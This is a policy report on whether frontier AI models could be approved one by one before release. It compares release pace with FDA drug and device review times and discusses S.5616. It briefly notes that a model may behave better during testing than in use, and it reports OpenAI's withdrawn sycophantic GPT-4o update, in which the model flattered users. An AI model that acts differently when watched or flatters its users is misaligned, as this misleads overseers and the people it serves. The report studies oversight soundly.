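# Frontier AI release pace and the feasibility of approving each model before release

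## What would approving each frontier model before release involve?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build them, and none needs the government's permission to release one in the United States. Under per-model pre-approval, a developer could not release a model until an authority had approved it. People who favour the idea usually point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which new drugs companies may sell.

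Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. The developer picks one checkpoint, often trains it further, adds safeguards and then releases it, which means giving people outside the company access through an app, through a connection for other firms' software, or by letting them download the weights. Outside testers may see the model before release, but the checkpoint they see may not be the one the public gets. The test window is the time they have with the model, or the time until their findings are due. The review clock is the period a regulator has to make a decision, with rules on when it starts and pauses. A tester could have a two-week test window within a 90-day review clock.

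### Four powers

People use "approval" loosely for four quite different powers.

The weakest is a right to know. In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the example of a 2023 executive order that required developers to report certain test results to the government but didn't require any decision to follow.

A government can test models before release without requiring approval. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that leading US developers agreed in May 2026 to let the government evaluate their models before release. At that time, the White House was still only considering an order that would make approval compulsory.

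An authority with the power to block can stop a release or withdraw a model that is already out. The testers need not hold this power, and its use need not depend on what they find. Anthropic said that before it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours on adversarial testing of the two models. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats all the safeguards, Quartz (2026) reported. Days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic shut both models down. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

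Under a true approval requirement, a developer cannot release a model until the authority approves it, whereas a power to block lets the release go ahead unless the authority intervenes. Much of the argument about release pace depends on this difference, because an overloaded office that can only block will miss problems, but one that must approve every model will delay every release.

### What "FDA-style" means

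Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking some further step, such as selling a product, and then uses the data from those tests to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the tests and the decision are required. The FDA's own regulation often doesn't meet this definition. Carpenter, who wrote a history of drug regulation at the FDA, points out in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the agency inspects food but does not generally decide which foods may go on sale.

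Each half reinforces the other. Because the regulator has to make a decision, it has a reason to check how the firm ran its tests. The firm needs approval, so it has a reason to run the tests the regulator's way and to run more of them than it would have chosen. If it has other products coming, it also wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell add that the main cost of such a system lies in the experiments done before the agency's decision. A fair comparison with AI therefore has to count the testing as well as the months an application spends under review.

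They list six conditions that make approval before release work for drugs. The first five are that the regulator can tell what the product is, who makes it, how to measure its risks, whether the firm ran the tests, and whether anyone is developing products secretly. The sixth is that the industry has a manageable number of firms, and that doctors, insurers and other institutions help keep the first five true.

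Frontier AI does reasonably well on some of these. Most of the companies that train the leading models are well known. Training takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could notice an unreported run. It is also so expensive that there may be only a handful of developers, all large enough to afford compliance departments. But cheaper training methods could bring in many small developers, and the law may not apply to developers abroad at all.

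The comparison with drug approval is weakest on measurement. A drug reviewer worried about liver damage knows what it looks like, has decades of research on it, and can estimate its probability from trials with many patients. Nobody has comparable indicators for catastrophic harm from an AI model. Testers tend to look for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

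They rank this mismatch and the difficulty of enforcing the rules as the greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI. Enforcement is patchy even for drugs. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. US drug law began in 1906 with inspection and the power to remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only from 1962. An AI approval regime could develop from lighter rules in the same way, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that a severe enough accident might leave little chance to learn from it.

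None of their six conditions concerns how often a firm releases a new product. This omission is understandable for a drug regulator, since a molecule doesn't change after it is approved.

### What is the product?

An AI model is not fixed in that way. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, passes some requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry among the topics of these requests, and the hand-over happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

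The number of products to approve depends on what the regulator reviews. A regulator who approves weights would count one new product, so approving Fable would also mean approving Mythos. A regulator who approves the finished service would count two, and would have to look again whenever Anthropic adjusted the safeguards, as it did when Fable 5 came back after its shutdown. Londoño writes that Fable 5 then had new guardrails and fell back on weaker models more often.

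Other parts of an AI system can change besides its safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model's weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's, can change how the model behaves without changing the weights, and so can tools such as web access or the ability to run code. Many such changes come from people outside the company that built the model. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model access the internet and source code. Someone outside OpenAI had built it within weeks of OpenAI adding plugins to ChatGPT. A regulator that had approved ChatGPT before the plugins were added would have approved something rather different from what people were soon running.

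A definition of the product wide enough to cover changes like these also multiplies the applications. In a draft statute, Dean W. Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model as the developer of a new one. If an approval law used that wording without a size limit, a firm adapting a model to its own paperwork might have to apply for approval.

The FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same pill. Carpenter and Ezell point out that when versions of an AI model differ, a regulator has to work out how far a finding about one version applies to the next.

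The law must also define which models it covers. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a definition in 2023, Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be easiest and a threshold of capability more accurate. The 2024 Senate bill discussed below used computing power, while the executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. With a compute threshold, a developer at least knows in advance whether the law applies.

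### From the 2023 hearing to S.5616

The FDA comparison became a serious part of the congressional debate on AI at that 2023 hearing. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules in plain English. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Marcus first proposed "a safety review like we used with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". Altman wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Altman also said that OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it. At that pace, a review of several months could have run alongside the company's own work.

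A month later, in the written *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment. A company would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data. This early proposal already had tiers based on the scale of deployment, and small research deployments would need little more than registration.

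Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* objected that licensing would slow innovation without reducing risk much.

In April 2024 four senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed licensing the largest models. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, would have required developers to undergo evaluation and obtain a licence before release. The licence would also have set how widely they could share the model. For example, a developer might have been allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

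By December, when the four introduced a bill with Senator Maggie Hassan, the licence had gone. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S.5616, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cyber. It would have worked like this:

- The developer evaluates its model with a test that a new office in the Commerce Department has designed, then sends in the results with a written notice.
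- The head of the office, an Under Secretary, may open a review or may leave the matter there.
- Any review must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice.
- The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment on finding insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait before releasing a model. It bans deployment only of models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited, and knowingly violating that ban carries up to ten years in prison. Read literally, the bill means a developer could release a model the day after filing its notice, unless the Commerce Department used its authority under the bill to write regulations on timing.

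The bill also sets no deadline for the office to accept a notice, and the review period starts only once it does. A developer facing a prohibition could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days for each, so a dispute that went through the initial review and both of these steps could last about nine months.

S.5616 has both of Carpenter and Ezell's elements, mandatory tests and a veto based on the results. But a model counts as approved if the government does not respond. The sponsors intended this default. Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes a "presumption of approval" and compares the reviews to those of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign investments for security risks. AGORA now lists the bill as defunct.

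In May 2026, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett revived the comparison with drugs. In a remark quoted by Encode AI, he suggested that developers should release future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The order that President Trump signed in June took a voluntary approach instead. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement.

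### Three ways it could turn out

If a government required approval of every frontier model, applications could pile up. The James Madison Institute warned in May 2026 of a "bureaucratic bottleneck", and Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expected real harm to innovation for little gain in security. These forecasts come from opponents and are weak evidence. Better evidence would compare the number of submissions, including changed versions, with the number of full reviews that a staff of known size can finish in a year. Waiting times at agencies that already require approval before release would also help.

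Approval could also become a formality, with decisions that arrive on time and change nothing. Approving models by default when a deadline passes, as in S.5616, formally rules out a queue but makes this outcome more likely. A high approval rate would not prove that approval had become a formality, because a good regulator might also approve nearly every application. If Carpenter and Ezell are right about incentives, firms facing a serious regulator do extra testing before they apply, and some will fix or drop a weak product at that stage. Better evidence would be whether reviewers ever ask for changes and get them, whether they have enough time for testing to find anything, and whether decisions cluster just before the deadline.

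Or the authority could give some releases a full review and the rest a light check. Marcus and the senators both had tiers in mind, based on how widely people would use a model. With a fast release pace, the tiers would also have to reflect how much a model had changed since its last approval. That works only if someone can identify the big changes before the full review. A quick test that developers could run on every version, and that reliably picked out those needing a full review, would be good evidence for this approach. Cases where a new tool or loosened safeguard looked minor, got the light check and then proved dangerous would be strong evidence against it.

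## How often are frontier models released and changed?

Between January 2025 and the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI released 34 flagship models, about one every three weeks. Including the smaller and specialised models in each family, the total is 98, about one a week. Adding new versions of existing models and announced changes to their behaviour brings it to at least 130, about one every five days. A law requiring approval of "each model" could refer to any of these three groups.

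Most of these dates come from the developers' own logs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and a similar log from Google (2026) record what each company makes available through its application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software use a model. xAI's dates come from the *Release Notes* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the name xAI's documentation now uses. Anthropic's dates come from endoflife.date, a publicly editable database of software release and end-of-life dates. A law that also covered Meta, or models that Chinese developers offer in the United States, would apply to more releases.

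### Flagship models

A flagship is the top model in a developer's general-purpose range at the time of its release. The table includes public previews and lists each model name once, at its first appearance.

| Period | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | xAI (Grok) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 (Feb 24) | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27) | 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) | – |
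| Apr–Jun 2025 | Opus 4 (May 22) | o3 (Apr 16) | – | 3 (Apr 3) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29) | GPT-5 (Aug 7) | – | 4 (Jul 9) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | 3 Pro (Nov 18) | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | 4.20 (Mar 10) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 24) | – | 4.3 (by May 27) |
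| Jul–Sep 2026 | Fable 5.1 (Sep 1) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3) | – | 4.5 (Jul 8), 4.6 (Aug 12), 4.7 (Sep 21) |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | 4 Argon (Oct 13), 4 Carbon (Nov 10) | – |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, Opus 4.5 on November 24 and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. The gaps between these releases were 56 and 73 days.

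The ten gaps between Anthropic's flagship releases have a median of 69.5 days, and the longest is 87. S.5616, a 2024 Senate bill, would have allowed 90 days for a review. If Anthropic had filed each flagship on the day it was released and the government had used all 90 days each time, Anthropic would have filed every flagship after the first before receiving a decision on the previous one. How long the models waited would depend on both the pace of filing and the number of reviewers.

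Choosing the flagships takes some judgement, and the medians are sensitive to the choice. Google's median is 93 days, based on six flagships. That count excludes four numbered models that Google released in its cheaper Flash line during the eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. Google called the first of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "most intelligent model" for sustained work on coding and agentic tasks (those in which the model takes actions itself). Including all four lowers the median to 48 days.

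Anthropic's release pace also depends on which models count as flagships. Opus was its top line until June 2026, when the company released Fable as a higher line. Still counting Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as flagships adds two releases and lowers the median gap to about 52 days.

xAI's notes omit Grok 4.3, although Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* describes it as xAI's latest flagship and gives May 27, 2026 as its release date on Google's platform. The model may have appeared elsewhere earlier. With Grok 4.3 included, xAI's median gap is 60 days, and it would still be 60 if the true date were a few weeks earlier. Leaving the model out raises the median to 97 days, which makes xAI look like a much slower developer than it is.

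Release dates can also depend on who gets access. OpenAI logged GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, but some customers already had it by then. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, at the US government's request, OpenAI first opened the GPT-5.6 family to around 20 organisations that the government had approved. An approval law would have required a decision before that preview if it defined release as any access outside the company, but not if it defined release as general availability.

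### Smaller models, versions and updates

Reviewing only flagship models would reduce a regulator's workload, but some other models are dangerous too. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and the government's restriction applied to all of them, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for investigating software vulnerabilities and reproducing them in authorised tests. It isn't OpenAI's flagship, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks would probably want to review it before release.

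The next table compares the three ways of counting. "Named models" adds the smaller tiers and versions for coding, cybersecurity and other specialized text work. "Versions and updates" adds new versions that a developer lists under an existing name, and announced changes to a released model's behavior. The 2026 figures run to the end of November.

| Developer | Flagships, 2025 / 2026 | Median gap | Named models, 2025 / 2026 | Median gap | With versions and updates, 2025 / 2026 |
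|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 / 6 | 69.5 days | 7 / 15 | 33 days | 7 / 15 |
| OpenAI | 5 / 5 | 75 days | 27 / 21 | 22 days | 34 / 34 |
| Google | 3 / 3 | 93 days | 7 / 11 | 29 days | 18 / 12 |
| xAI | 2 / 5 | 60 days | 3 / 7 | 56 days | 3 / 7 |
| All four | 15 / 19 | – | 44 / 54 | – | 62 / 68 |

The gaps for named models are measured between release days, so models released on the same day count once. None of the figures include image, video or voice models. Including them would add 13 OpenAI models in 2025 and 17 in 2026, based on endoflife.date's list of the company's API models. The figures also exclude OpenAI's restricted biology models, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-6 Rosalind.

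The named-model figures for OpenAI come from the same list, plus GPT-4.5, which the list omits because it was a preview. The list dates GPT-5.2-Codex to December 18, 2025, but OpenAI logged its arrival in the API on January 14, 2026, so the choice of date determines which year's total includes it. The Anthropic list lacks Claude Mythos Preview, which appears in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and would raise the Anthropic count by one.

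The counting rule affects some companies' totals more than others. Over two years, OpenAI's total rises from 10 under the narrowest rule to 68 under the broadest. Anthropic's doubles from 11 flagships to 22 named models, but counting changes to models already on sale adds nothing because its list has no entries for them. Its total is certainly too low, since Fable 5 came back from its shutdown in June 2026 with new guardrails and its return isn't listed.

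Part of the increase comes from how companies name their models. Anthropic's named models went from 7 to 15 in a year, but since June it has released each of its three top models as both a Fable and a Mythos. Counting each pair once reduces the 15 to 12.

In 2025, Google released new versions of a model under the same name. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared as an experimental model on March 25, as new previews on May 6 and June 5, and as a stable release on June 17. A stable release can have the same weights as the last preview, so these may be fewer than four different models. In 2026, Google gave its revised Flash models new numbers instead, releasing 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 between July 21 and September 2. If a law required approval for each new name, Google would have needed one approval for the 2025 series and three for the 2026 series, regardless of how much the models changed. Google could also have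 reduced the number of approvals in 2026 by keeping the same name for each revision, as it did in 2025.

Even the widest count leaves out versions that only testers see. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that was compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked, cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 as showing that the biosecurity testers at SecureBio assessed two checkpoints before release. A regulator might see several candidates for every model that reaches the public.

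The table leaves out several models whose weights anyone can download, none of which was its developer's flagship. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and two safety classifiers based on them in October. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Gemma 3n in May and two sizes of Gemma 4 in April 2026. These models would still matter to an approval authority because the developer can't recall copies that other people hold.

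### Is the pace rising?

Frontier models are released more often now than in 2023. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the longest records, the gaps between flagship releases became clearly shorter in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo 237 days after GPT-4, GPT-4o 189 days after that, and o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 122 days later, in September 2024. All nine of its gaps since GPT-4.5 have been shorter than 122 days. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 109 days after Claude Opus 3, an improved version under the same name 123 days later, and Sonnet 3.7 125 days after that. Every gap since then has been shorter than 90 days.

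The pace at both companies then held fairly steady. OpenAI released a flagship a median of 73 days after its previous one in 2025 and 75 days in 2026. For Anthropic, the medians were 65.5 and 69.5 days. Based on these two companies' flagships, there is no strong reason to expect a review office's caseload to double next year.

xAI did speed up. It went 244 days between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, then released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks. Its next model has taken longer. Musk said on November 10, 2026 that Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He blamed part of the delay on an engineering rewrite. At the end of the month the model was still in reported beta testing with no release date, as Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) noted. One company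 can release three flagships in a quarter and none in the next, which is awkward for an office with a fixed number of reviewers.

The trend in all named models is less clear. OpenAI released 5 named text models in 2023, 5 in 2024, 27 in 2025, and 21 in the first eleven months of 2026. The early counts are somewhat too low because endoflife.date leaves out previews such as o1-preview. Anthropic already had nine named models in 2023, four of them with the same date in March, and its yearly total didn't exceed nine until 2026.

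### How long does a flagship stay on top?

A flagship stays its developer's best model until the next one arrives, typically two to three months later, based on the medians above. But Gemini 2.5 Pro held that position for 238 days, GPT-5.1 for 28, and Claude Opus 4.8 for 12, until the more capable Fable 5 came out.

Gemini 4 Argon was available for a particularly short time. Google released it on October 13, 2026 as its most capable model, and released Gemini 4 Carbon 28 days later. On December 1, Google announced that it would redirect all Argon requests to Carbon from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's log. A 90-day review starting on Argon's release date would have ended about a month after customers lost access to the model.

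That is an extreme case, and most models stay on sale long after they lose the top spot. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's best model for 73 days, but the company doesn't plan to retire it until January 2027, about 14 months after launch. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active Claude models and two more that it had deprecated but not yet switched off. An approval therefore stays useful after a better model comes out. But the authority would also have to track a growing number of older approved models, any of which might need another review if someone found a new way around its safeguards.

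### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some releases don't come with a new name. OpenAI offers programmers a model called "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT users currently have. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026 and changed the model behind it on May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. The log entries repeat nearly the same few sentences each time and don't describe what changed. OpenAI warns that chat-latest will keep changing and recommends other models for software that people depend on.

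Google sometimes redirects an old model name to a newer model. On March 9, 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since December 1, according to Releasebot, programs that still request Gemini 2.5 Pro have received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a regulator had already approved both models, it would have nothing new to review, but the firm using the program would still have a different model. Google warned that the switch could break some existing software.

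Developers also change how much a model thinks before it answers. According to the February 4 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more careful answers. OpenAI took 25 days to fix the mistake and explained it publicly only then. An approval rule could not have required OpenAI to apply before making the accidental change, because OpenAI didn't know it was making it.

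Developers can't always describe even the changes they intend. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the new model's responses differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that "training these models can be more discovery than invention" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is a serious problem for any system that sends only important changes to full review, because such systems usually start from the developer's account of what changed.

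### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o, which was then almost a year old. The company adjusted when the model saved memories about a user and improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also made what it called "subtle changes" to how the model responded, to make it more proactive and better at steering conversations towards a useful result.

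Four days later OpenAI withdrew the update. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had described the update as an improvement in tone and a few skills and had kept the model's name, so a count of flagships or named models would not include it.

The announcement gave no safety test results, and OpenAI later published a separate account of what it had missed. Its note on the August 2024 update gives some idea of how it judged such changes, saying that OpenAI had found "through experiment results and qualitative feedback" that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. User preference is a reasonable way to choose between two writing styles but a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like being flattered. If the April 2025 update went through mainly the same kind of test, a good score would not have ruled out flattery and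 might even have resulted from it.

In a similar but smaller case that June, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in the number of responses flagged for their content. OpenAI had intended the new version to improve the length of the model's answers. The release notes have no entry for the original deployment, so anyone following them learned about the new version only when OpenAI removed it.

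Both cases are evidence that small updates can matter, but they are weaker evidence for requiring approval of every update. A reviewer would have had to find a problem that OpenAI's own staff had missed, probably by testing for sycophancy in particular, without being told to expect it. Real use exposed the fault in a few days, but people were using the faulty model during that time. The harm from a fault that helped someone build a weapon would also be much harder to undo than the harm from one that made ChatGPT too agreeable.

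A rule covering every update would also apply to repairs. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Under a strict rule, customers would have had to keep using the faulty models until the authority approved the repaired ones. Going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not necessarily require a new review, since the authority would already have approved that version.

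## How long do drug and device reviews take, and what do their clocks measure?

The FDA typically approves a priority drug about eight months after the application arrives, and a standard one after about twelve. OpenAI and Anthropic replace their flagship models roughly every ten weeks. These figures alone don't show that approving each model is infeasible, because the eight and twelve months start late in a drug's development, and the FDA's official clocks stop while the company works on an answer.

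### A new drug

Before a company applies to sell a new drug, it tests the drug in animals, then in small groups of people to find a safe dose, then in larger trials to see whether it works. This usually takes several years. During that time, the FDA can halt a trial it considers unsafe. If the company asks, the FDA will also assess the design of an important trial before the trial begins, and it aims to do so within 45 days. It received 133 such requests in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* on drug fees.

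When the trials are over, the company sends the FDA the results and details of how it makes the drug. The FDA has 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. It aims to decide within ten months, or within six for drugs that could greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition. If the drug contains an ingredient the FDA has never approved, or is a biological product such as a vaccine or gene therapy, the review clock starts only after the 60 days, so the company waits about twelve months or eight in total. For a new version of an older drug, the clock starts on the day the application arrives.

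The FDA has promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications, and it usually exceeds that target. For new-ingredient drugs and biological products filed in fiscal 2024, it decided on time 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard applications that had either received a decision or passed their deadline.

The FDA's decision can be a rejection. According to preliminary figures, the agency approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of its standard ones in the first round of review. When it turns an application down, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the clock stops. The company can spend years fixing them. Resubmitting the application starts a new clock of two or six months, depending on the type of resubmission.

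The FDA rejected Ryoncil, a cell therapy made by Mesoblast, twice before approving it. The first review took 8.0 months, and Mesoblast resubmitted the application 28.0 months later. The second review took 6.0 months, and Mesoblast took another 11.2 months to respond. The FDA then approved the product after a third review of 5.4 months. All three reviews count as on time, but the whole process took nearly five years. The FDA had the application for less than 20 months of that period.

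The FDA can also extend the deadline by three months if a company submits a major amendment, such as a large batch of new data. The review of Encelto, an eye implant with priority status, took 10.5 months from submission to approval and still met its deadline.

The FDA puts the median time from receipt to approval in fiscal 2025 at 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 months for standard ones. If an application needed more than one round of review, these medians include the time the company took as well as the FDA's. The standard median had jumped to 15.0 months in fiscal 2023, partly because many applications that year had extensions. For novel drugs alone, Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* found a median of 11.7 months for 2024. *Accelerated Approvals Perked Up While US FDA Excelled At Being Average* (Silverman, 2026) reported that most measures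 for 2025 matched the ten-year average.

All of these medians leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, and the on-time percentages leave out applications that it refused to file. Anyone using these figures to plan an AI approval office would therefore be planning for the better applicants.

### Fees, deadlines and staff

The deadlines come from a bargain that Congress first enacted in 1992. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and the FDA commits to deciding within set times. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates a letter of commitments with the industry and invites public comment on it. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set level. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, describes this rule as a way to stop fees from replacing taxpayers' money.

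The companies therefore help set the FDA's deadlines, but a product isn't automatically approved if the FDA misses one. Under the 2024 Senate bill S.5616, a missed deadline would have resulted in approval.

The current PDUFA agreement expires in September 2027. According to *PDUFA VIII*, by the industry group MichBio, the proposed replacement keeps the existing review times. It would also let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, when a factory inspection has found problems that the company is trying to fix (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

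This system is expensive. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in drug fees in fiscal 2025. It reported that fees and public money together paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. In the same year it received 157 original applications, 75 of them for biological products or drugs with new ingredients.

Those 75 take an average of 7,849 staff hours each to review, or nearly four years of one person's full-time work. A new version of an older drug takes an average of 2,922 hours. Multiplying these averages by the year's applications gives about 830,000 hours, the work of roughly 400 people, or only 8% of the 5,153. The rest of the staff time goes to work such as advising companies during their trials, checking thousands of changes to approved drugs, monitoring safety after approval, and administration. The estimate is rough, but an AI office that budgeted only for reviewing applications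 would probably be much too small.

Funding doesn't guarantee that an agency will have enough reviewers either. The FDA ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent drug fees, yet it filled only 24 of the new posts it had promised the industry, down from 100 the year before. Layoffs and early retirements also cut its staff in 2025. By November 2026, the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

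### Devices

Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes, and the FDA asks for more evidence when a device is riskier or less familiar.

Most devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If no such device exists but general rules and specific safeguards can control the risks, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. Makers of later devices of the same kind can then use the new one as their point of comparison. The riskiest devices, such as many implants, need premarket approval, for which the maker must provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

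The main device clock counts "FDA days", the days a submission is under review at the agency. If the FDA asks a question on day 50 and the company takes three months to answer, the clock still reads 50 when the answer arrives. For a 510(k), the goal is to decide 95% of submissions within 90 FDA days, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a consultancy's guide to the device agreements. The agreements also set goals for average total time, which includes the days the company spends responding. The current goals are 112 days for a 510(k) and 285 for premarket approval.

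An unofficial guide, rapath's *MDUFA Performance Goals & Timelines*, gives goals of 150 days for a De Novo request and 180 days for an original premarket approval. The guide presents both as total times, but they are probably FDA days, because it also presents the 510(k) goal of 90 FDA days as a total time.

An agency can meet nearly all its deadlines while companies wait longer than the agreed total time. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* on device fees, the agency met 14 review goals and missed one for submissions from fiscal 2024, with two still undecided. For fiscal 2023, it met 15 and missed one. Both missed goals were for total time, on 510(k)s in 2024 and on premarket approvals in 2023.

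Recent waits have been even longer. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) reviews took about 156 days on average, and premarket approvals took nearly 599, up from about 402 in 2025, according to figures from the investment bank BTIG reported by MedTech Dive. The premarket approval average covers only 23 approvals, and BTIG attributed the rise to a few outliers, so the 510(k) figure is a better guide to an ordinary wait. The next device agreement probably won't speed up reviews much. The draft sets the 510(k) goal at 128 days in 2028, returns it to today's 112 by 2032, and leaves the premarket approval goal at 285, MedTech Dive reported.

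The table compares the goals with the actual times. The device volumes are the consultancy Emergo by UL's approximate counts of authorisations, and the drug volumes are applications received in fiscal 2025.

| Route | Official goal | Latest actual time | Yearly volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, priority review | 6 months, plus the 60-day check for new ingredients and biological products | Median 8.0 months | 66, including 19 that the FDA had not yet sorted |
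| Drug, standard review | 10 months, plus the same check | Median 12.0 months | 91 |
| Device, 510(k) | 90 FDA days; 112 days in total | Average 156 days | 3,238 |
| Device, De Novo | 150 days | – | 27 |
| Device, premarket approval | 180 FDA days; 285 days in total | Average 599 days | 41 |

The 510(k) route handles by far the most products. The FDA's whole device centre had the equivalent of 1,782 full-time staff in September 2025, about a third as many as the drug programme, and it cleared more than 3,000 devices that year. It can do this because a maker only has to show that its device is close enough to an older one. The weakness is that the older device may have reached the market the same way.

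### Faster routes

The FDA can get a drug to patients sooner by shortening its review or by requiring less evidence before approval. Priority review shortens the review. Accelerated approval mostly saves time in the trials, because the FDA accepts an early sign that the drug is likely to help, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company has to confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale. An AI law could also allow release on early evidence, but it would need to specify what the developer still had to prove and by when.

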